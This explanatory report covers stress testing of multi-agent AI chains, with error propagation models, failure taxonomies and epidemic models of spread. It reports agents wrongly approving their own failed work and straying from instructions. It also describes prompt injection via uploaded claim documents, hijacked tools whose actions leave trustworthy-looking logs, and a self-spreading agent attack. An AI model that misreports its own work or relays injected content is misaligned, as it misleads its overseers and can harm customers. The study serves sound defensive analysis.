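# Stress testing chains of AI agents that depend on other agents and tools

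## What is a chain of AI agents, and what does it mean to stress test one?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, letting it plan a step, act through tools and read the result. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and turn documents into structured records. In an agent chain, the output of one agent or tool becomes the input of another, either in a straight line or with branches and loops. An agent ecosystem is made up of many chains, often run by different organisations, that share models, tools, packages or marketplaces. These links let several agents divide a long job, but they also mean that a mistake, or text planted by an attacker, can spread to components that were working properly.

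Companies have only begun to build such chains on purpose. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report by the research organisation Gradient Institute, funded by the Australian Government, describes the market in mid-2026. It draws on conversations with insurers, financial firms, online marketplaces and startups. Most of these organisations had several agents but had not connected them. Coding agents, which hand subtasks to worker agents in parallel, were the main exception. Customer-facing systems with several agents usually passed a case through fixed stages, often with one agent active at a time. Some agents interacted without anyone planning it, through shared documents, calendars and codebases.

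### The parts of an agent

Reid and colleagues describe the loop in three steps. The model plans how to make progress, acts with whatever tools it has, and observes the outcome, repeating these steps until the task is done. The model only produces text. A program around it, the harness, turns that text into actions and the outcomes back into text, and may stop for a person's approval. Further software, the scaffold, supplies the tools, the memory and the access to outside services. The loop separates an agent from a workflow, in which programmers fix the sequence of model calls beforehand, though errors can still pass from one step to the next in a workflow.

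A tool is any function or service that an agent can call, such as a web search, a database query or a bank transfer. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for how agents discover and call outside tools. Its documentation, Model Context Protocol (2025), describes three roles: a host application that contains the model, clients inside the host, and servers that offer tools, data and ready-made prompts. Each client connects to one server, which may run on the same machine or elsewhere. The project's July 2026 release announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026), reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits. Downloads don't measure how many agents are running, but they give an idea of how much software relies on the standard. The same release removed sessions from the protocol, so each request is now independent of earlier ones. If a server needs to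 keep track of something between calls, the developers suggest that it issue an explicit handle for the model to pass back, which means some of the chain's bookkeeping passes through the model's output.

A skill is an installable bundle of written instructions, often with code, that gives an agent a new ability. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025 in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) and made it an open standard that December. According to the standard's site, Agent Skills, an agent first loads only each skill's name and description. When a task matches, it reads and follows the full instructions, running any bundled code it needs. Memory files hold notes that an agent saves in one session and rereads in another. Many coding agents also have a standing instruction file, which loads at the start of every session, as Agentic Software Engineering's *SKILL.md*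 explains. An error in that file can therefore affect everything the agent does, whereas an error in a skill has no effect until a task matches.

A chain's topology is the pattern of who passes information to whom. In one common pattern, called hub-and-spoke, an orchestrator agent splits a job into parts, gives them to specialised delegates and assembles the results. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) notes that the delegates generally cannot see the whole task, so if the orchestrator divides it badly, they all work from the bad division. The report also describes looser arrangements, including swarms in which agents talk freely to one another and networks of long-running agents that each look after one department.

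### An insurance claim and what lies under it

Suppose a storm cuts the power to a house and 250 dollars' worth of food spoils. The customer uploads a claim form and photographs. A reader agent extracts the name, the date and the amount. A researcher agent looks up the policy and checks whether there was a storm. A decision agent approves or refuses the claim and sets the amount to pay. A payment tool, which is ordinary software with no model inside, moves the money.

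The invented example resembles a real system for food-spoilage claims, which Allianz launched in Australia in July 2025 and describes in *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*. The system has seven agents: a planner, a security agent, one agent each for coverage, weather, fraud and payout, and an auditor that writes up the others' decisions for a human. Allianz says the agents take less than five minutes and a person makes the payment decision. According to its *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, the total time for claims under 500 Australian dollars fell from around seven days to less than one. The invented chain differs in that it pays small claims without a person's involvement. This is plausible, since Allianz processed 49.7% of its German pet insurance claims fully automatically in 2025.

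Four boxes on a diagram would cover the reader, the researcher, the decision agent and the payment tool. What the claim actually depends on is a longer list:

- the language model, which a provider hosts and can change, and which may be the same one for all three agents
- the harness and scaffold around each agent
- the software packages underneath, such as an MCP kit or a document parser, along with every package that those import
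- the MCP servers and the services behind them, here a policy database, a weather service and a bank
- the written instructions, which include prompts, skills and memory files
- the data, from the customer's uploads to the records of past claims
- the credentials that let each component into the next, above all the key that moves money
- the cloud and network on which all of it runs
- the staff who handle exceptions

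A shared dependency is a model, tool, package, credential or data store that several agents rely on. Shared dependencies also change over time. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from six national cyber agencies in five countries, warns that tools and agents may load new packages while they run. As a result, two claims handled an hour apart may pass through different software.

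### Fault, compromise, propagation and correlated failure

A **fault** occurs when a component behaves incorrectly by accident, not because of an attacker. For example, the reader might drop a decimal point and record 25,000 dollars instead of the 250.00 on the form. The weather service might time out, or the researcher might state that the policy covers spoiled food when it does not.

A **compromise** occurs when an attacker gains influence over a component. For example, a customer might upload a document containing text that the reader mistakes for an instruction from its user (a prompt injection), or an attacker might take over the weather service. The harm depends more on what the compromised component can get other components to do than on how important it looks. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical attacker who takes control of a minor tool in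 a procurement agent's workflow. The attacker thereby gains the agent's broad access to contracts and payments. Other agents trust the procurement agent's output, and the audit logs look legitimate because a trusted identity performed each action.

**Propagation** is the passing of a fault or harmful content from one component to the next. The reader's figure of 25,000 dollars passes into the researcher's summary, then to the decision agent, then to the bank. A **cascade** occurs when affected components go on to affect others, so that the damage exceeds the first failure. For example, the insurer might store the inflated payment in its claims history, which a fraud-checking agent consults to judge what payout is normal. The single misread number would then distort decisions about customers unrelated to the original claim.

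A **correlated failure** happens when several agents fail together because of a shared cause, whether or not they pass anything to each other. Suppose the model provider issues an update, and the model begins to read 03-07 as 7 March instead of 3 July. The agent that reads the claim form misdates the claim, and so does a fraud-checking agent that uses the same model and reads the original form independently. The two agree, so each seems to confirm the other. Other insurers that use the model get the same error that morning, even though their systems are not connected.

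One way to tell propagation from correlated failure is to ask whether the second agent would still have failed if its link to the first had been cut. If not, the failure spread from the first agent. If so, the two failures share a cause, and checking the messages between the agents would not have helped. Real cases can involve both. An auditing agent built on the same model as the reading agent may have the same blind spot that caused the reading agent's mistake, and so miss it. This may be why the two Gradient Institute reports classify shared models differently. The 2025 report lists "monoculture collapse", the failure of agents built on similar models, as a separate failure, while the 2026 report treats a shared model as a condition that makes cascades and false agreement more likely.

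Faults and compromises can also combine. In another hypothetical case from the Australian Signals Directorate, a small flaw in orchestration makes agents replan repeatedly until the system runs short of resources. Some agents fail and produce false statements, which other agents accept as true. In the confusion, an agent then picks a malicious or badly configured tool, which feeds harmful instructions back into the system. An investigator who looked only for an attacker would miss the orchestration flaw that started the failure.

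### Three settings of governance

How much anyone can see or repair depends partly on who runs the agents. Reid and colleagues classify each deployment by the pair of interacting agents with the least shared governance.

Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. The claims chain has singular governance if the insurer sets each agent's goals and permissions and no outside agent takes part. The insurer trusts the agents because it knows where they came from.

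Under federated governance, several organisations place agents in a shared environment and accept common rules, while each still governs its own agents. The participants may agree on the rules, or one party, such as a marketplace, may set them. The chain enters this setting when a customer's AI browser files the claim under the insurer's terms of use. The 2026 report uses Allianz's claims system as an example of federated governance.

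In open environments, agents interact without a common authority. The insurer accepts documents from anyone, so it may receive some written by an unknown agent that no third party vouches for. The insurer can base its trust only on what it can verify, which may be nothing.

A chain can move from one setting to another without any change to its own code. If an insurer built its system for human customers, the chain gains an outside agent as soon as one of those customers sends an agent in their place. The classification also covers only agents, which leaves out most of the supply chain. Reid and colleagues count a vendor that runs the underlying model as a joint deployer of the same agent, so a chain can fall under singular governance and still depend on a model, a weather service and hundreds of packages that the insurer does not control.

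### Why safe parts can make an unsafe whole

Reid and colleagues wrote in a 2025 report that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". Even if an insurer tests the reader, the researcher and the decision agent separately and gets good results for all three, the chain may still be unsafe.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves, in a mathematical model, that safety is not compositional, meaning that a system can be unsafe even if each of its agents is safe in isolation. In the model, agents can send numbers to one another, and a system is unsafe if it calls a dangerous program. An agent is safe in isolation if a system containing only that agent is safe on every input. The proof gives examples of pairs of such agents that are unsafe together. Treating the whole system as one bigger agent avoids the problem but can take a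 lot of computation. For one class of systems, any dangerous call must come within the first *N*ⁿ steps, where *n* is the number of agents, so a finite check can determine whether the system is safe. If *N* were 1,000, checking a system of three agents could take up to a billion steps.

The proof shows that such pairs exist, but not how often they occur in practice. Real cases can be quite ordinary. Reid and colleagues describe a buyer's agent that sends a supplier's agent an order for coffee, with quantity 18 and delivery date 03-07-2026. The buyer means 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier understands 18 crates on 3 July. Each agent correctly follows its own organisation's conventions, so testing either one alone would not reveal the failure, which occurs only when the two interact.

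The 2025 report notes that combining agents can also help, since several agents voting on an answer may correct one agent's error, much as averaging does in statistics. Testing the parts separately therefore does not show whether combining them will make the system more or less reliable.

### What makes a test a stress test

A stress test checks whether a whole system keeps working, fails safely and recovers under a severe but plausible shock. Three better-known kinds of test are narrower.

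| Test | What it asks | On the claims chain |
|---|---|---|
| Capability benchmark | How well does a model or agent do a set task? | Give the reader 1,000 old forms and count the correct fields |
| Security test of one agent | Does this agent resist hostile input? | Give the reader hostile documents and see whether it obeys them |
| Routine reliability check | Does the system work on an ordinary day? | Measure speed, uptime and error rates on normal claims |
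| Stress test | Does the whole system withstand a severe shock and recover? | Simulate a storm's worth of claims while the weather service returns wrong data, and follow the money |

The storm is a good shock because the same weather that multiplies the claims can also disrupt the service that verifies them. Testers can then observe each part of the definition. The chain keeps working if customers with valid claims still get paid. It fails safely if doubtful claims wait for a person, however long the queue. It recovers if staff can find the wrong payments, reverse them, and remove the false records from the claims history and the memory files before the next storm.

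Testers often create the shock through fault injection, which means deliberately causing a controlled fault to observe how a system responds. Using fault injection does not by itself make a test a stress test. For example, switching off the weather service while the researcher handles a single claim shows how the researcher responds but very little about the chain. The nearest equivalent in the 2026 report, "integration, stress, and chaos testing", therefore checks whether the composed system contains, amplifies or recovers from a fault.

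*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that many benchmarks still test a single boundary, such as the one between an agent and its tools, while real failures cross several. It adds that a defence may stop working once a later component has transformed the information. For example, a filter that catches a hostile sentence in the customer's upload may miss the same content in the researcher's summary.

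## How does one agent's error reach the final result?

A chain of agents can go wrong without an attacker. In the insurance example, the reader agent records 25,000 dollars for spoiled food instead of 250.00. The researcher agent may notice that this is too much for the food in a household fridge, or it may copy the figure into its summary. It may also search for policy terms that fit such a large claim, adding a second mistake. Whether the insurer pays the wrong amount depends on what each later agent does with the number.

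### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose that handling a claim takes 20 steps, that each step goes right 98% of the time, and that one wrong step spoils the result. The chance that all 20 go right is 0.98 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 67%. One claim in three fails, although each step looks reliable. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, write this chance as *p*ᵗ, where *p* is the probability of success at one step and *t* is the number of steps. They also turn the formula round, to find the length *H* at which the chance of finishing falls to a chosen level *s*:

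*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

If each step succeeds 98% of the time, the chance of finishing drops below one half at 35 steps, compared with 69 steps at 99%. Halving the error rate therefore roughly doubles the length of job a chain can handle, which is why small gains in reliability per step matter so much for long jobs.

The formula assumes that every step has the same chance of success whatever happened before it, that nothing later repairs an error, and that the job needs every step. Engineers often avoid the last condition by having several components do the same work. If three agents each answer the same question with 98% reliability, make their mistakes independently and take a majority vote, the vote is right about 99.9% of the time. If they handle three different parts of a claim, all three must be right, which happens about 94% of the time. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026)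 points out that an orchestrator's agents are usually in the second situation. They work on different subtasks, so adding agents doesn't add copies that could outvote an error.

### Later agents can correct an error or build on it

Real chains can do better or worse than the formula predicts. Sinha and colleagues found one reason they do worse. They gave language models a list of common words, each paired with a number, and asked them to keep a running total as words from the list came up one after another. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were almost perfectly accurate on the first step. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error, because its accuracy at each step fell as the task went on.

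To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of the model's earlier answers to contain more or fewer errors. The more errors the record contained, the more often the model got the 100th step wrong. The researchers scored only whether the model added the new number correctly, so a wrong total carried over from earlier steps didn't count as an error. Models that reason in writing before they answer did not show the effect, so it may be weaker in agents that run on such models. The experiment also tested only how a model responds to its own past answers, and an agent may react differently to another agent's errors.

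*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, concludes that independent compounding is a useful baseline but that experiments have not confirmed it as a law. One of its examples is Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a very long time. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it went off course and rarely recovered. This looks like a process that usually goes well but occasionally collapses, and a smooth decline of 2% per step would not produce that pattern. The survey reports that nobody can yet reliably predict what sets off the collapse.

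Chains can also do better than the formula. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 short chains on questions from ten fields of knowledge, using GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B. They split each answer into single claims and compared those with reference facts, using a similarity measure and a language model as judge. They then gave each answer a hallucination score between 0 and 1, where a higher score means less support for its claims. In chains of three agents, the average score fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last, so later agents removed more unsupported material than they added.

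Despite that improvement, factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, apparently because the later agents lost or altered some correct statements while revising the doubtful ones. The set-up also made correction easier, because every agent received the original question and all the earlier answers. In the claims chain, a decision agent that sees only the researcher's summary has nothing to compare it with, but it might notice the missing decimal point if the insurer also gives it the customer's form.

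### What went wrong in 1,642 recorded runs

Controlled experiments like these follow one kind of error at a time. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) instead examines what goes wrong in ordinary runs. It uses 1,642 traces, which are complete records of what the agents wrote and did, from seven open-source frameworks for building agent teams. The tasks included programming, mathematics and general office-style questions. In an initial comparison, the seven systems' failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7%.

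The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) sorts 14 failure modes into three groups. To build it, six experts read 150 traces, averaging more than 15,000 lines each, without a preset list of failures. They noted whatever went wrong until new traces stopped producing new kinds of failure. Three of them then labelled the same small batches separately, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. By the last rounds they reached a kappa of 0.88. Kappa measures how far two people agree beyond chance, and 1 is perfect agreement.

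| Group | Share of labelled failures | Most common modes |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not recognising that the task is finished (12.4%), disobeying the task's instructions (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), guessing instead of asking (6.8%) |
| Verification | 24% | Checking wrongly (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

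The shares add up to 100%, so they show how the failures divide among the modes, not how many runs contained each one. They also rest mostly on the output of OpenAI's o1 model, which labelled the full collection. On a small set of traces, o1 matched the experts in 94% of its decisions, but that figure overstates how well it detects failures, because most modes are absent from most traces and "absent" is usually the right answer. When o1 reported a failure mode, the experts agreed 83% of the time, and it missed 23% of the modes they had marked.

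One of the recorded failures resembles the claims example. An agent in charge of a phone app knew what format the app required for usernames but did not tell the supervising agent. The supervisor didn't ask, kept trying to log in with the wrong username, and the task failed. Such cases are uncommon in the data. Withholding information and ignoring another agent's input are the failure modes most clearly about messages between agents, and together they make up less than 3% of the labelled failures. Many of the others, such as repeating a step or stopping too early, could happen to an agent working alone. Errors may still often pass from one agent to the next, because the labels record kinds of bad behaviour, and a false figure can pass through several well-behaved agents without being labelled.

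Cemri and colleagues argue that many of these failures come from the team's design, not only from weak models. As evidence, they changed ChatDev, a framework in which agents play the staff of a software company, while keeping the model the same. Giving the chief executive agent the final say raised task success by 9.4%. Adding a check of the finished program against the original goal raised it by 15.6%. The existing checks were so shallow that ChatDev approved a chess program that compiled but was too buggy to use. Success rates stayed low even after the changes. The models tested, mainly GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old, so the study's failure rates are probably more out of date than its list of failure modes.

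### MAST on newer models and other kinds of team

*IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) later applied the taxonomy to more recent models. It labelled 310 traces of an agent that investigates faults in computer systems, run on three different models. The agent found 75.5% of what it should have found with Gemini-3-Flash, 28.6% with Kimi-K2 and 12.4% with GPT-OSS-120B. Its failed runs contained an average of 2.6 failure modes with Gemini-3-Flash, 4.7 with Kimi-K2 and 5.3 with GPT-OSS-120B.

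Sebin and colleagues interpret the higher counts as a sign that errors compounded. In the weaker models' runs, a small early mismatch between reasoning and action often led the agent to stray from its instructions and then from the task. After a minor tool error, for example, Kimi-K2 sometimes stopped investigating its assigned incident and began debugging its own scripts. The counts alone cannot prove this interpretation, since a weak model might make five unrelated mistakes in one run. Still, the gap between the three models suggests that the choice of model matters more than the ChatDev changes alone would indicate.

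Faulty checking separated failed runs from successful ones most clearly. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which covers the same three models on IT incidents, reports how often agents wrongly approved their own work. With Gemini-3-Flash, this happened in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. The rates were 83% and 43% for Kimi-K2, and 94% and 50% for GPT-OSS-120B. An agent can evidently check badly and still succeed if its work happens to be right. Other supposed faults were often harmless. For example, more than 90% of successful Kimi-K2 runs included repeated steps, and an engineer investigating an outage also looks at the same reading several times.

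The IBM study tested one agent with tools, so it shows how errors build up within an agent but not how they pass between agents. MAST has a different gap, in teams whose agents belong to different owners. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), the taxonomy comes from systems in which the agents share an orchestrator and a workspace. Where each agent keeps its own private context, three of the failure modes do not arise, including repeated steps, the most common one. New modes appear instead, such as an agent failing to discover that another agent has an ability it needs. A customer's AI browser filing a claim with an insurer's agents is an example of this less-studied setting.

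### Following a disturbance from agent to agent

A taxonomy of failures cannot predict how much of an early error will reach the final result. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a model to do this, called REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents). It treats each agent somewhat like an amplifier in a sound system, so the effect of the whole chain can be worked out by measuring what each agent does to its input. The method has four steps.

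1. The researchers run the same question through the same agents twice, once normally and once with an error added to the text that one or more agents read. A language model acting as observer compares the two runs at every agent's input and output. It scores the difference from 0 to 1 on each of four channels: factual errors, hallucination, faithfulness to sources and irrelevance to the task.
2. For each agent, they estimate an **input map**. This describes how the original disturbance and the changes in other agents' messages combine into a change in what the agent reads.
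3. They also estimate a **response map** for each agent, which describes how a change in what it reads becomes a change in what it writes. The map is a grid of four by four numbers, because a change on one channel can produce a change on another. For instance, a factual error in the input may lead the agent to invent an explanation for it.
4. They then chain the maps together in the order in which the agents ran. From this point on, the model needs only the size of the original disturbance, and it uses its own predictions for everything in between.

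The calculation is easiest to follow with one channel and a single number, the gain, for each agent. Suppose a misprint on the customer's form causes a disturbance of 0.4 in what the reader agent sees. The reader has a gain of 0.9, so it passes on slightly less than it receives. The researcher has a gain of 1.2, so it enlarges the disturbance, perhaps by looking up the wrong section of the policy. The decision agent has a gain of 0.5 and halves it.

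0.4 × 0.9 × 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.216

The disturbance is 0.36 after the reader, 0.432 after the researcher and 0.216 in the final decision. An insurer that tested only the researcher would find that it makes errors worse, even though the whole chain roughly halves them.

Most workflows also have branches. Suppose the reader also sends its output directly to the decision agent, whose input map adds the two messages at full strength. The direct path contributes 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.18, and the path through the researcher contributes 0.216. The total is 0.396, so almost the entire disturbance reaches the result. A second path can also carry correct information, which is how the agents in *Hallucination Cascade* repaired one another's answers. REPA captures that benefit only indirectly, through lower estimated gains.

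The full model does the same sum with matrices. Let *z* be the original disturbance, *B* the part of the input maps through which it enters, *M* the response maps, and *W* the combined effect of passing one link and going through the next agent. The predicted changes in all the agents' outputs are then:

(1 + *W* + *W*² + … + *W*ᴸ) × *M* × *B* × *z*

The 1, the identity matrix, covers the agents that the disturbance reaches directly. *W* covers what arrives after one link, *W*² after two, and so on up to *L* links, the length of the longest path in the workflow. The final agent's entry is the prediction for the result. If agents pass work back and forth, the researchers count each turn as a separate agent, which turns the loop into a longer chain, so the sum still ends.

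### How well the predictions hold

Yu and colleagues tested REPA on three Qwen models and six workflows: a straight sequence, parallel voting, debate, a hierarchy, rounds of feedback, and a mesh in which agents exchange messages widely. They also built a benchmark, ErrPropBench-10, with 1,500 questions in ten settings. Seven cover subjects such as DNA, black holes and the Roman Empire, and three use existing question sets that require facts from several documents.

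The errors did far more damage when they reached every agent that read the shared input, cutting accuracy by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When the same kind of error reached only one agent, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points, probably because the others still had the correct version. The damage also depended on the workflow. With Qwen2.5-14B, an error in the shared input cut accuracy from 38% to 8% in the mesh, but only from 34% to 28% in the workflow with rounds of feedback.

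REPA was good at predicting which conditions would let the most error through. On HotpotQA, one of the multi-document collections, the rank correlation between its predictions and the measured changes averaged 0.84 over the three models, where 1 would mean a perfect ordering. Direct regression, which fits a single map from the disturbance at the start to the change at the end and ignores the agents in between, reached 0.47, so knowing the error's path through those agents helps. Across the ten settings, REPA's correlation averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.50 to 0.93.

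REPA's predictions of the size of a change were much less impressive. On HotpotQA, the average error was between 0.22 and 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, only slightly better than the 0.25 to 0.26 of direct regression. On the photosynthesis questions, REPA ordered the conditions well, with a correlation of 0.82, but its predictions of the size of the change were off by an average of 0.39. An insurer could use such a model to decide which of two designs to examine first, but not to set a limit on how far an error will spread.

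The researchers also used REPA to choose which one agent should receive relevant retrieved documents. Compared with no retrieval, this raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points and used 16% more tokens (the units of text that a model processes). Giving the documents to every agent used considerably more tokens and was not always better. Because these tests used clean inputs, they show that REPA can find a good place to add information, but they don't show that the added documents stop an error already in the chain.

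REPA measures how much the content changes, not the probability of failure, so the 0.216 in the example doesn't mean that 21.6% of claims go wrong. A reworded explanation could score high even if the payment stays the same, and a misplaced decimal point might score low because it barely alters the text. The clean run can also be wrong, in which case a change may be an improvement.

These measurements have weaknesses. For the main predictions, the researchers told the observer which error they had added and instructed it not to treat that information as evidence. In a later audit that used a different procedure, the observer agreed well with two stronger models about factual errors and less well about hallucination, but the researchers note that this does not validate the earlier scores. They also needed about 100 paired measurements for stable estimates, and they tested only one family of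 models in fixed workflows. A chain that chooses its tools as it runs, as many agents do, would be harder to map.

### How the arrangement of agents changes the outcome

REPA predicts the effect of a given workflow, whereas *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compared arrangements of agents directly. The study tested 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on tasks ranging from web research to software repair. Each combination had the same tools and a similar computing budget, so a team of agents could not perform better merely by doing more work.

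| Arrangement | How the agents connect | Error amplification | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | No other agents | 1.0 | 46.6% |
| Centralised | An orchestrator directs and checks the others | 4.4 | 46.3% |
| Hybrid | An orchestrator, plus some messages between the others | 5.1 | 45.2% |
| Decentralised | All agents debate with one another | 7.8 | 47.7% |
| Independent | No messages; software joins the outputs at the end | 17.2 | 37.0% |

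The figure of 17.2 estimates how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the tokens in the run records, and does not mean seventeen times as many wrong answers. Kim and colleagues calculated that teams fail only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. On average, independent agents failed on 63.0% of tasks and single agents on 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18. Decentralised teams had the highest success rate despite having the second-highest amplification.

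Error amplification also did little to explain performance once the researchers accounted for other features of a team, such as its efficiency. They used one value per arrangement across all six benchmarks, so the measure cannot show whether errors spread further in some kinds of work than in others. The figure for independent agents does not measure a cascade like the one in the insurance example, because those agents never read one another's work. Their mistakes go straight into the combined answer because nobody compares the outputs.

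The type of task made a much larger difference. On financial analysis, where agents can study a company's filings, news and operations separately, centralised teams scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. On a planning task set in Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, every team arrangement did worse than a single agent, and independent agents scored 70% lower. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the object in three turns, while a team used its budget assigning agents to look up what was already visible.

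In centralised teams, an orchestrator's checks reduced omissions much more than numerical errors. Single agents left out facts they had already established in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases, compared with 8.3% for centralised teams. Errors that built up through rounding and unit conversion occurred in 20.9% to 24.1% of cases with single agents and 18.3% with centralised teams. The rate rose to 26.4% in hybrid teams, as the agents passed the faulty numbers on.

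## What do models of epidemics and bank failures say about spread?

REPA, the method Yu and colleagues proposed, follows an error through a workflow with a known end. An agent ecosystem often has no such end, because each agent that picks up a false statement can repeat it to others. Epidemiologists have long modeled this kind of open-ended spread, and economists have modeled how one bank's failure can bring down the banks that lent to it. Researchers have recently begun to apply such models to agents.

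### The reproduction number

In the simplest model, called a branching process, each affected agent passes content to a fixed number of contacts, and each contact has the same probability of adopting it, which means accepting it and passing it on. The reproduction number, R, is the number of contacts multiplied by the probability of adoption.

Suppose a false claim about an insurance policy circulates among agents that each write to four others. If 20% of the contacts adopt the claim, R is 4 × 0.2 = 0.8. The first agent affects 0.8 others on average, those affect 0.64 more, and so on. The average outbreak, including the first agent, has this size:

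1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5

Many outbreaks are smaller than five. In 41% of cases (0.8⁴) no contact adopts the claim, and the outbreak ends with the first agent.

If 30% of contacts adopt the claim, R is 1.2 and the sum has no limit. The outbreak can then keep growing until it runs short of unaffected agents, but it may still die out by chance. It dies out if each of the first agent's four contacts either rejects the claim or adopts it and starts a branch that dies out. Each branch has the same probability of dying out as the whole outbreak, *q*, so *q* = (0.7 + 0.3*q*)⁴. The solution below 1 is about 0.6, so about four outbreaks in ten keep growing.

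Small measurement errors matter a great deal when R is close to 1. An R of 0.9 gives an average outbreak of 10 agents, and an R of 0.95 gives 20. With four contacts per agent, those values of R correspond to adoption rates of 22.5% and 23.75%.

The calculation also assumes that contacts decide independently, which is doubtful if they all run on the same model. A 20% adoption rate could mean that one false claim in five convinces every copy of the model and the rest convince none. The calculated R would still be 0.8, but one claim in five would spread to every agent it could reach.

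### Agents with different roles

Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, extend the model to agents of different types. They replace the single R with a table called the next-generation matrix. For each type of agent, the table lists how many agents of that type and of every other type one affected agent affects in turn.

For example, suppose an affected orchestrator affects three workers on average, and an affected worker affects 0.2 orchestrators. Over two hops, one orchestrator then affects an average of 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 other orchestrators. R, the average growth factor per hop, is the square root of 0.6, or about 0.77, so the outbreak shrinks. It affects an average of ten agents in total if it starts with an orchestrator and three if it starts with a worker.

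Wu and colleagues warn that testing a single step is not enough to determine R. Such a test can measure how often an agent acts on harmful material that testers give it, but R also depends on how often agents exchange material in practice, whether the receiver passes it on, and how soon the agent or its operator corrects the problem.

Measuring a whole matrix of influence between agents is difficult even with three agents. In *Contagion Networks*, Liu (2026) had copies of DeepSeek-chat judge one another's answers and measured how far each judge shifted the others towards particular styles of reasoning, such as working step by step. The average shift was 0.202, compared with 0.134 when coin flips replaced the judges. With only six pairs in each condition, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.18).

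Liu treats a growth factor above 1 as the sign of a cascade in a fully connected network. Liu acknowledges that any positive influence between the agents produces such a factor, because the matrix gives every agent an influence of 1 on itself. Without that self-influence, the measured factor of 1.39 falls to 0.39, which in an epidemic model would mean that the influence dies out.

### Recovery, and two numbers called R₀

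An affected agent can recover if its operator resets it or if it checks a source and drops a false claim. In the SIS model (susceptible, infected, susceptible), an agent that recovers can immediately be affected again. This suits agents better than a model with lasting immunity, because a reset agent may reread the document that misled it.

The SIS model uses two rates: how fast one affected agent affects others when nearly all the others are unaffected, and how fast an affected agent recovers. R is the first rate divided by the second. If R is below 1, the outbreak dies out. If R is above 1 and the outbreak survives its early stages, it settles at the point where new cases and recoveries balance, with a share of 1 − 1/R of the agents affected. For example, if R is 4, three-quarters of the agents are affected at any moment, though not always the same ones.

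*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses this model to project how far a self-spreading attack might travel among 40,000 agents on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform. It assumes that each agent is in contact with five others in every cycle of interaction, and that an affected agent has a 5% chance per cycle of being cleaned up. The adoption rates come from the paper's own tests and range from 40% to 84%, depending on the language model.

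The paper uses these figures to calculate two quantities and writes both as R₀, the usual symbol for R at the start of an outbreak.

| | New cases per cycle | Ratio of spread to clean-up |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | contacts × adoption rate | ln(1 + new cases per cycle) / −ln(1 − chance of clean-up) |
| Lowest adoption rate (40%) | 5 × 0.40 = 2.0 | 1.10 / 0.051 = 21 |
| Highest adoption rate (84%) | 5 × 0.84 = 4.2 | 1.65 / 0.051 = 32 |

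The first is a speed, and the second is closer to the number of agents that one affected agent affects before clean-up, so the tenfold difference doesn't mean that clean-up made the spread worse. With a 5% chance of clean-up per cycle, an agent stays affected for 20 cycles on average. At two new cases per cycle, it would affect 40 others. The paper's figure is lower because the logarithms convert both numbers to continuous rates, under which newly affected agents start affecting others within the same cycle and account for some of that cycle's growth.

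Only the ratio has a threshold of 1. An outbreak could grow even if each affected agent affected only 0.2 others per cycle, because with a 5% chance of clean-up the ratio would be 3.6. If each affected 1.2 others per cycle but operators cleaned up 60% of affected agents, the ratio would be 0.86 and the outbreak would shrink. The paper's statement that any R₀ above 1 guarantees a self-sustaining outbreak is therefore wrong if R₀ means new cases per cycle. If R₀ means the ratio, the statement holds only on average, since an outbreak that starts with one agent can die out by chance.

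Zhang and colleagues project that 95% to 97% of agents would be affected in the long run if operators cleaned up 5% of affected agents in each cycle, and 37% to 58% if they cleaned up half. These percentages follow from the ratio R and the formula 1 − 1/R, so they are only as reliable as the assumptions behind R. Both the clean-up rate and the five contacts were assumed rather than measured.

The contacts also have to keep changing. An agent with the same five contacts throughout could affect at most five different agents, not 21, however long it stayed affected, although it could affect some of them again after they recovered.

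### When some agents have far more contacts

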